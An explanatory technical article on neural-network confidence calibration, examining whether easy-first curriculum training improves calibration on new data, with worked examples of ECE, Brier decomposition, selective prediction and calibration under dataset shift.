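# Does Training on Easy Examples First Improve a Classifier's Calibration on New Data?

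## Confidence, calibration and easy-first training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into species or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which give each answer with a probability that it is right. People use this probability to make decisions. In medical imaging, for example, images classified with low confidence go to a physician, and a confident mistake may skip review (Penso, 2025, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*).

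Calibration is the agreement between a network's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. Curriculum learning means training on easy examples first and adding harder ones later. Its proposers wanted networks to learn faster and make fewer errors, and did not address calibration. Curriculum learning could still plausibly affect calibration, because the weight an example gets during training influences the network's confidence on it. Whether this improves calibration on new data is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires some formal setup.

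### From raw scores to confidence

For each input, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit of that class. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as cat, fox or dog, and its logits for the three classes are 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's confidence is the probability of the class it predicts, so it predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.84.

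Doubling all the logits, to 6, 2 and 0, leaves the prediction as "cat" but raises the confidence to 0.98. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while confidence depends on how far apart the logits are, so the two can diverge during training. One measure of that distance is the margin, the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class. If the animal is a cat, doubling the logits raises the margin from 2 to 4.

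Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. A group of predictions is overconfident when its average confidence is above its accuracy, and underconfident when it is below. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that one network can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. He also stresses that calibration is a property of a model on a dataset. A single prediction is either right or wrong, which isn't enough to tell whether a confidence of 0.8 was correct.

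Calibration is also not enough by itself. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help choose which X-rays a physician should see.

### Why confidence keeps rising

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on labelled examples. The usual choice is cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Greater confidence lowers this loss when the network's answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. For the photograph above, doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 if the animal is a cat, but raises it from 2.17 to 4.02 if it is a fox.

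Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its average over fresh data is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Minimizing it with unlimited data would therefore produce calibrated probabilities. But a training set is finite, and each example usually has a single label with no indication of uncertainty. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss on each example without changing any prediction, so no finite weights minimize the training loss.

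In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeated small downhill steps, on data that a linear rule can separate without error. They proved that the weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore about doubles the weights and the logits, which is the change that took the cat example from 0.84 to 0.98. The proof extends to several classes and, under restrictions, to one layer of a deep network. For a whole deep network it is an analogy, but it fits what people observe.

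*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports experiments in which the loss on test examples rose late in training. The rise came from misclassified examples, for which the network assigned increasingly high probability to a wrong class. The loss on correctly classified test examples showed no matching increase.

### Are modern networks overconfident?

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap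 between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet.

They then varied the design of the networks and found that calibration error grew with depth and width. It also grew when they added batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, and when they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy peaked. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have established causes, but one of their training curves fits the mechanism above well. Late in the training of a deep ResNet, error on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on the same images got worse, because the network's confidence was becoming less reliable.

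The standard account is that deep models are mainly overconfident. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) reaches this conclusion and links overconfidence to networks with more parameters than the data can determine, to overfitting and to weak regularisation (too little constraint on how closely the network fits its training set).

Newer networks are not always overconfident, though. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image models of that time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters that LeNet and ResNet use. Model size and amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, so they considered architecture a major factor. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three later models were systematically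 underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038.

Overconfidence is a reasonable guess for a network trained from scratch on a small benchmark with plain cross-entropy, but a poor one for a heavily pretrained model with strong regularisation. This matters for claims about curricula because a schedule that lowers confidence would improve the 2017 ResNet's calibration and worsen ConvNeXt's.

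### Easy examples first

A curriculum combines a difficulty score, which ranks the training examples from easy to hard, with a pacing function g(t), which sets how many of the easiest examples are in use at training step t. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe drawing each training batch at random from those g(t) examples. With 50,000 images, for instance, training might begin on the easiest 10,000 and use all 50,000 by the time it is 80% complete.

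Wu and colleagues treat the order of examples as a setting separate from the schedule, so they can run the same schedule with the hardest examples first (an anti-curriculum) or in random order. In the random version, the training set still starts small and grows, unlike in ordinary training. This version serves as a control because if it does as well as the curriculum, the ranking by difficulty contributed nothing.

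Easy-first training goes back at least to Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman trained a small recurrent network, which feeds its previous state back in as an input, to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with relative clauses and subject-verb number agreement. The network failed to master the task when it was trained on the full mix of sentences from the start. Elman then split training into five phases. The first used 10,000 simple sentences, the second used 7,500 simple and 2,500 complex ones, and the share of complex sentences kept rising until the fifth phase used nothing else. Trained this way, the network mastered the task and also handled new sentences.

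Elman compared the network's outputs with the likelihood of each next word, as estimated from the data. This is closer to measuring calibration than counting errors would be, but it does not compare confidence with accuracy. Because the network had failed at the task without staging, the result is about whether it could learn the grammar at all.

The term "curriculum learning" comes from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, who also note that later work by Rohde and Plaut had seriously questioned Elman's conclusions. They define a curriculum as a sequence of reweighted versions of the training data:

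Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z), with λ rising from 0 to 1.

Here P is the full training distribution and W_λ(z), between 0 and 1, is the weight on example z at stage λ. As λ increases, no example's weight may fall, and the mix of examples must grow more varied (its entropy must rise). At λ = 1 every weight equals 1, so the last stage is ordinary training on all the data. Any effect of a curriculum on the finished network's confidence must therefore come from the network parameters that the early stages produce or from the training time they use up.

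In Bengio and colleagues' main classification experiment, a network with three hidden layers classified shapes as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Over 20 random starting points, test error was lowest when the network spent the first half of the permitted 256 passes on the easy set. Because this curriculum used more images in total, Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse than the curriculum network. In a second experiment, a language model began with the 5,000 most frequent words and worked up to 20,000. The average log rank of the correct next word was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it.

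They offered two explanations. A learner may waste less time on noisy or difficult examples that it cannot yet use, and the early stages may steer the weights towards a region where the final solution is better. Both explanations concern speed and accuracy, and the experiments measured only error rates and ranks. The language model produced scores for ranking words rather than probabilities, so its calibration could not be checked. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 models and also judged curricula by accuracy. They found almost no gain in standard training, but a real gain when training time was short or some labels were wrong.

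### Four cells

A curriculum may improve calibration on some examples but not others, so there are four cases to consider: easy and hard examples from the training set, and easy and hard examples from held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the network never trained on.

Whether a change in confidence improves calibration depends on the accuracy for the same group of examples. If accuracy is 0.95, raising average confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 removes an underconfidence of 0.05, but raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 doubles the overconfidence from 0.02 to 0.04. Knowing only that a curriculum raised confidence on easy examples is therefore not enough to tell whether it improved calibration on them.

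The table below uses invented numbers for a curriculum that makes a network more confident on easy examples and less confident on hard ones. For simplicity, accuracy stays the same.

| Cell | Accuracy | Confidence without curriculum | Confidence with curriculum | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, training | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 → 0.01, better |
| Hard, training | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 → 0.10, worse |
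| Easy, held-out | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.04, worse |
| Hard, held-out | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 → 0.10, better |

In both pairs, confidence moves in the same direction on training and held-out data, but calibration improves on one and worsens on the other. This happens because a large network ends up classifying nearly all its training examples correctly, including hard ones, so almost any confidence below 1 is too low on those examples. Accuracy is lower on held-out data, and can be much lower on hard examples. A proof or experiment that covers only training data therefore doesn't show whether easy-first training improves calibration on new data, even if it is correct.

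Calibration error can also change because accuracy changes. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet photographs more and more severely, the underconfident models made more mistakes, but their calibration error fell because their accuracy dropped towards their confidence, which had been too low. A network can therefore become better calibrated by becoming less accurate, so a change in calibration error means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

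Pooling easy and hard examples can completely hide miscalibration. For example, a network might have average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.95 on easy held-out examples, and average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.60 on an equal number of hard ones. Its average confidence and accuracy over the whole set are both 0.775, even though it is underconfident by 0.05 on the easy examples and overconfident by 0.05 on the hard ones.

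## What a deployed classifier needs from its confidence

Whether an overconfidence of 0.05 does harm depends on how people use the confidence. Some uses need the number itself to be accurate. Others need only a good ranking, in which correct predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones, and a badly calibrated network can provide that as well as a calibrated one.

### When to automate a decision

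Suppose an organisation can either accept a classifier's answer on a case or send the case to a person. A correct automatic decision costs nothing, a wrong one costs w, and a review costs r and always gives the right answer. If the classifier is right with probability p, accepting its answer costs (1 − p)w on average. Automation is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)w < r, which means p > 1 − r/w.

If a wrong decision costs 20 and a review costs 1, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The threshold drops to 0.80 if a wrong decision costs 5.

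The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970, according to *Answer or Abstain* (2026). *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies a version of Chow's rule to a system that answers questions from clinical databases. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and withholding the answer scores 0, so the system should answer when p, the probability that its answer is right, is at least λ/(1 + λ). The paper notes that the rule is optimal only for calibrated probabilities, so the system calibrates its estimate of p before applying the threshold.

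The threshold of 0.95 applies to p, the true chance of being right, but the classifier supplies only its confidence. Suppose that cases marked 0.96 are right only 88% of the time. The organisation automates them because it expects errors to cost 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 per case, less than the 1 it would pay for a review. The errors actually cost 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 per case, so a thousand such cases cost 2,400, compared with 1,000 if they had all been reviewed.

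Underconfidence also wastes money, by sending people cases that the classifier would have got right. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) uses a public set of 47,837 IT support tickets to study automatic routing into eight categories. With illustrative costs of 5 for a wrong route and 1 for human triage, the rule gives a threshold of 0.80. But when five cut-offs were compared for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on a separate set of labelled tickets, 0.60 had the lowest cost. On the test tickets, that cut-off cost 0.472 per ticket, against 0.556 at 0.80 and 0.763 for automating everything. The classifier was underconfident. Gupta's figures imply that it was right on about 95% of tickets where its confidence was between 0.80 and 0.90. With costs of 20 and 1, the best cut-off was 0.79, whereas the rule gives 0.95.

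Gupta's result also shows that calibration isn't strictly necessary for this use. Anyone with enough labelled cases can search directly for the cut-off with the lowest cost. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares calibrating one model's confidence scores and then using a single cut-off with keeping the original scores and fitting a separate cut-off for each group of cases. Each method saved up to 0.028 per item over a single cut-off on the original scores, in a setting where answering everything cost 0.306 per item. But tuned cut-offs hold for only one set of costs. Someone has to tune them again if a review becomes more expensive or a mistake would be worse for one patient than for another, whereas a calibrated confidence works with any cost ratio.

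### Uses that need the number and uses that need the ranking

A classifier's confidence also needs to be calibrated when it is combined with other evidence. Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray as showing disease with confidence 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A blood test then comes back negative, which is one-eighth as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the test is independent of the X-ray given the patient's condition, the odds of disease fall to 4/8, a probability of 0.33. But if only 60% of X-rays labeled with confidence 0.8 show disease, the odds should have started at 1.5 to 1, and the final probability is 0.16. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the probability is above 0.25 would then order one only because the classifier was overconfident.

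A classifier only needs to rank cases well when the number to be selected is fixed in advance. A hospital with 20 free intensive-care beds can give them to the 20 patients with the highest predicted risk, and a company that wants to automate 80% of its tickets can pick the most confident 80%. Halving every probability would leave both choices unchanged. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI for antimicrobial resistance, makes the same distinction. An uncalibrated model can still rank patients for review, or run at a fixed cut-off whose error rates someone has established on outside data, but it cannot support a threshold that assumes a predicted 0.3 means a 30% risk.

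In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to choose between measures. For quotas of uncertain size, they recommend the AUC, which measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For independent decisions where the harm from each kind of error is uncertain, they recommend proper scores such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is sensitive to both ranking and calibration. Accuracy suits only decisions in which both kinds of error are equally harmful. Yet in their survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, and fewer than 15% of papers used a proper score.

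Calibration matters near the thresholds in use, so even a proper score can mislead if it averages over thresholds that nobody uses. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk. Recommended risk thresholds for prescribing the preventive drug tamoxifen range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, adjusted for a threshold of 2%, had the worst Brier score overall, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When Flores and colleagues counted only thresholds in the recommended range, it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

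### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage, and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

For example, a classifier might make ten predictions, of which the fifth, eighth and tenth most confident are wrong. The last column of the table shows the lowest possible risk, which the classifier would reach if it ranked all seven correct predictions above the three wrong ones.

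| Predictions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The table needs no confidence values, only their order. Any recalibration that keeps the order therefore leaves the curve where it was.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied the gap between real classifiers and a perfect ranking, which would place every correct prediction above every wrong one. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, consistently reduced ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder predictions, but only slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed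 the gap most because it changed the ranking.

On Gupta's tickets, logistic regression's confidence helped separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Its error rate was 15.3% on all tickets, 5.0% on the 70.5% it was most confident about, and 1.8% on the most confident 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI language model, gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 when Gupta prompted it with examples, and was right on 45.9% of them. Recalibration changed every confidence to 0.480 and cut ECE from 0.541 to 0.021, but the confidences still could not rank the tickets because they were all the same.

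A curriculum that only rescaled confidence, without changing how the classifier ranks cases, might help with decision thresholds based on the cost of errors. It would not help a company whose classifier answers only the 80% of cases it is most confident about. That company would benefit from a better ranking, even if expected calibration error (ECE) stayed the same.

### Why errors on hard cases cost more

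Miscalibration costs money only when it changes a decision. Suppose an error costs 20, a human review costs 1, and the organisation automates cases with confidence above 0.95. If an easy case is right 97% of the time but gets a confidence of 0.99, the overconfidence is harmless, because the organisation would automate the case either way, at an average cost of 0.6. A hard case that is right 80% of the time should go to a person, and it does if its confidence is 0.80. If its confidence is 0.96, the organisation automates it instead, and the average cost rises from 1 to 4. A curriculum that improved calibration on easy examples but raised confidence on hard ones could therefore make the system more expensive to run.

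This argument assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability q, a review costs r + (1 − q)w on average, and the threshold for automation becomes q − r/w. With the same costs, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85. On cases where the reviewer does no better than the classifier, review wastes money however low the classifier's confidence is.

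Something similar happens when the reviewer is another model. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) passed questions from a small language model to one about twelve times larger. They used disagreement among the small model's repeated answers in place of a classifier's confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.871. Using it to choose which questions to pass on raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points over choosing the same number at random. The larger model helped mainly on moderately difficult questions, because the small model already got the easy ones right and both models failed on the hardest. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, passing questions on was the wrong remedy because both models lacked the knowledge.

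### An example from breast screening

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports how Dutch researchers tested selective prediction on 41,469 past screening mammography examinations of 15,522 women. Their AI model estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise two radiologists read the examination, as they normally would. The researchers used half of the data to set the thresholds and the other half to evaluate the strategy.

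The model's predictions were certain for 38% of examinations, which reduced the radiologists' reading workload by the same share. The strategy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, against 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, against 23.9. The model's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations with certain predictions and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertain cases were harder to classify. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to fall into the uncertain group.

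According to Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers, the predicted probability of cancer was not always a good guide to certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. The team instead compared several uncertainty measures and fitted the thresholds to past cases, so the strategy depended more on ranking and a tuned cut-off than on calibrated probabilities. But both halves of the data came from the same screening programme in Utrecht, so the study does not test how well the strategy would work with another hospital's scanner or patients.

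### When deployment data differ from test data

A network's accuracy can drop on new data without a matching drop in its confidence. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse when the data change, even where accuracy partly holds up. Recent medical studies have found large effects.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, calibrated five networks and averaged their predictions. On held-out images from the development dataset, ECE was 0.0138 and AUC was 0.94. On images from a second dataset, with no recalibration, ECE was 0.1899 and AUC was 0.79. The second dataset had a smaller share of malignant nodules (38.4%, compared with 71.5%), and its images came from different sources. With its thresholds unchanged, their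 triage policy cautiously sent 83.7% of the new images to a radiologist, leaving little of the work automated.

Sometimes a classifier still ranks cases well on new data but is poorly calibrated. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a predictor of treatment-resistant thyroid cancer on patients from another site. Its AUC there was still close to 0.90, but only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. A clinic could have used its ranking but not its probabilities. Ranking can also get worse on new data. When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test images more severely, the classifiers' rankings fell further below perfect, so abstaining removed fewer of their errors.

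Data also change over time within one hospital. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* describes a model whose ECE was 0.058 in cross-validation and 0.353 on patients from 2024. The model was trained on only 210 cases, so the small sample may explain some of the rise. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine clinical use without changing the models or their thresholds. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in ranking. Missing inputs and delayed data gave earlier warning than patient outcomes, which take time to arrive.

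The broadest recent evidence on images comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on data with realistic changes, such as a new scanner, tissue stain, location or patient population. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated on the changed data than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped further. Without any correction after training, calibration on the changed data was usually best when models were trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, two techniques that discourage high confidence.

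Better calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on data like the training set, probably because lower confidence helps only where accuracy has dropped. A curriculum that lowers confidence could likewise appear to hurt calibration on ordinary held-out data but improve it at a new hospital, so a test of whether easy-first training improves calibration has to specify the kind of data.

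## Measuring calibration on easy and hard examples

### From predictions to a calibration error

The tester runs the trained network on the test data and records, for each example, the network's confidence and whether its prediction was right. In a study of curricula, the tester also needs each example's difficulty group.

Calibration on new data has to be measured on held-out examples, not training examples. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, with several optimisers (rules for updating the weights). With one of them, Muon, ECE fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images.

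The next step is to sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence. The most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width, according to Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. For each bin B_m, the tester computes the average confidence, conf(B_m), and the share of right predictions, acc(B_m). With n predictions in total and |B_m| of them in bin m,

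ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

The table below shows 200 invented predictions in bins of width 0.1. The gap is confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
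| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 32 | 0.86 | 0.80 | +0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 91 | 0.97 | 0.91 | +0.06 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.062. Half of that comes from the top bin, which has a moderate gap but contains half of the predictions.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence instead of its centre, because predictions often bunch at one end of a bin. The top bin here has its centre at 0.95 but an average confidence of 0.97, so its point belongs at 0.97.

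ECE doesn't measure the direction of the gaps. Adding them up with their signs gives the network's average confidence minus its accuracy, here 0.852 − 0.800 = 0.052. This signed gap is never larger in size than ECE. If it is smaller, as here, the network is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

### Bins and their alternatives

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. It suits applications where one badly calibrated confidence level could be dangerous, but it depends heavily on small bins. In the table, it is 0.15 and comes from a bin with only 20 predictions, where three more correct answers would have closed the gap.

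Bins of equal width work poorly when most confidences are close to 1, as they usually are for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Nearly all predictions land in the top bin, and the other bins hold too few to give a reliable accuracy. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. To compare the two, Roelofs and colleagues fitted curves to the outputs of ten trained image networks, which gave them realistic cases with a known calibration error, and then drew simulated test sets from those curves. Equal-mass bins came closer to the true error for every binned measure they tried. But Lane notes that these bins become wide where predictions are sparse, and accuracy may vary a lot within a wide bin.

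Any kind of bin has edges, so a tiny change in one confidence can move a prediction into the next bin and make ECE jump. Kernel estimators avoid this by estimating the accuracy at each confidence from all nearby predictions, giving closer ones more weight. The tester then has to choose how quickly the weights fall off, which is no less arbitrary than choosing the number of bins. Smooth calibration error takes another approach, which Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, describe as a search over test functions. It is the largest value that the average of

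w(confidence) × (correct − confidence)

can reach, where "correct" is 1 or 0 and w is any function between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than its input. If a network is overconfident around 0.9, a function that is negative there picks this up without any bins.

Smoother calibration measures are not always more accurate. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator was the least biased for perfectly calibrated networks but the most biased for realistic ones. Morosini and colleagues checked ECE against a kernel measure and got closely matching results on training data. A claim about a curriculum is safer if it holds under at least two calibration measures.

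### Brier score, log loss and refinement

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. For the question of whether a prediction is right, the Brier score is the average of (confidence − correct)². Log loss is the cross-entropy used in training, computed on held-out data. Both are proper losses. For the Brier score this takes one line to show: if a prediction is right with probability p and the network gives it confidence c, the expected score is

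p(c − 1)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c = p.

Averaging this over all predictions splits the score into two parts. Let a(c) be the accuracy of the predictions made with confidence c. Then

Brier score = average of (c − a(c))² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c)).

The first average is the calibration loss. The second, the refinement loss, is small when the confidences separate predictions that are nearly always right from those that are nearly always wrong. *Calibeating* (2022) illustrates the difference with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, while the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, so the difference between their Brier scores, 0 and 0.25, comes entirely from refinement.

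If each of the 200 predictions in the table had its bin's average confidence, the Brier score would be 0.149, the sum of a calibration loss of 0.005 and a refinement loss of 0.144. Removing all the miscalibration would only lower the score to 0.144, so a curriculum that lowered it to 0.140 would have improved refinement. A better Brier score or log loss alone is therefore not evidence of better calibration.

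Log loss splits in the same way, with different formulas for the two parts, but it is more sensitive to extreme errors. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.0001, that example has a loss of 9.2 and adds 0.046 to the average over 200 examples. Lane points out that this is a serious problem when some test labels are wrong, because a correct answer can receive a large loss.

According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), the calibration loss is the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of the finished network's probabilities would remove, and the refinement loss is the part that would remain. If a curriculum improves only the calibration loss, an adjustment after training could in principle achieve the same improvement. But if the network gives an easy and a hard example the same probabilities, an adjustment that uses only those probabilities has to treat both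 examples alike.

### When errors on easy and hard examples cancel

Suppose a network gets 95% of 800 easy test examples right and 50% of 200 hard ones, and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.86. All 1,000 predictions then fall in one bin, and 760 + 100 = 860 of them are right. Accuracy is 0.86, the same as the confidence, so ECE is zero. Yet the network is underconfident by 0.09 on the easy examples and overconfident by 0.36 on the hard ones.

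ECE would detect opposite errors in groups with different confidences, because the groups would mostly fall into different bins. Here both groups have the same confidence, so using more bins or a kernel would not reveal their errors.

The remedy is to repeat the whole calculation within each difficulty group g:

gap_g = conf(g) − acc(g)

ECE_g = Σ (|B_m,g| / n_g) · |acc(B_m,g) − conf(B_m,g)|

Here B_m,g contains the predictions from group g in bin m, and n_g is the size of group g. In the example, the gaps are −0.09 and +0.36, so the group ECEs are 0.09 and 0.36. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.144, while the pooled ECE is zero. If the group and pooled ECEs use the same bins, this weighted average can never be lower than the pooled ECE, because pooling can only cancel errors of opposite sign.

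Such cancellation happens in practice. The model in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* chooses among user-supplied answers. On 1,065 test questions, its pooled ECE was 0.073, but the unweighted average over four groups of questions was 0.143. It was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. *UniJev* (2026) describes a model that seemed slightly underconfident overall, with average confidence of 0.753 and accuracy of 0.792. About half of its image answers had confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, and nearly all of those were right. But its few text answers with confidence above 0.95 were right only 70% of the time.

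People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested for it in 11 language models, which stated their confidence in words or numbers instead of through a softmax. Each model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and gave its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the actual probability, so the researchers could vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

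Their explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reasoning model with a similar pattern across whole benchmarks. The model was underconfident on MATH-500, a relatively easy set of mathematics problems, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 percentage points on the harder MinervaMath.

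Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy separately on easy and hard examples shows whether an image classifier trained without a curriculum is underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones. If it is, raising its confidence on easy examples and lowering it on hard ones would improve its calibration.

Calibration within groups is a simple case of multicalibration, which *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) traces to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018. For a chosen family of groups, it requires that

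P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p

for every group and every confidence level in use. The groups may overlap, so "hard", "taken at night" and "hard and taken at night" can all belong to the family. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) summarises the result by the ECE of the worst group, which would be 0.36 in the example above.

Two difficulty groups may be too coarse. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, questions with three to five options had an average gap of only −0.05, but the gap ranged from −0.22 for Japanese text to +0.15 for Arabic. Dividing the hard examples into several levels helps, as long as each level has enough predictions to estimate the gap.

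### Difficulty must not depend on the outcome

The groups in multicalibration must be functions of the input alone (see the formal definition in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, 2026). This condition is easy to break when sorting examples by difficulty.

If a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 and 80 are right, those predictions are perfectly calibrated. If the 20 wrong predictions are then labeled "hard" and the 80 right ones "easy", the sorting alone produces a hard-easy effect. The hard group looks overconfident by 0.8 because its accuracy is 0, while the easy group looks underconfident by 0.2 because its accuracy is 1. The average calibration error, weighted by group size, rises from 0 to 0.32.

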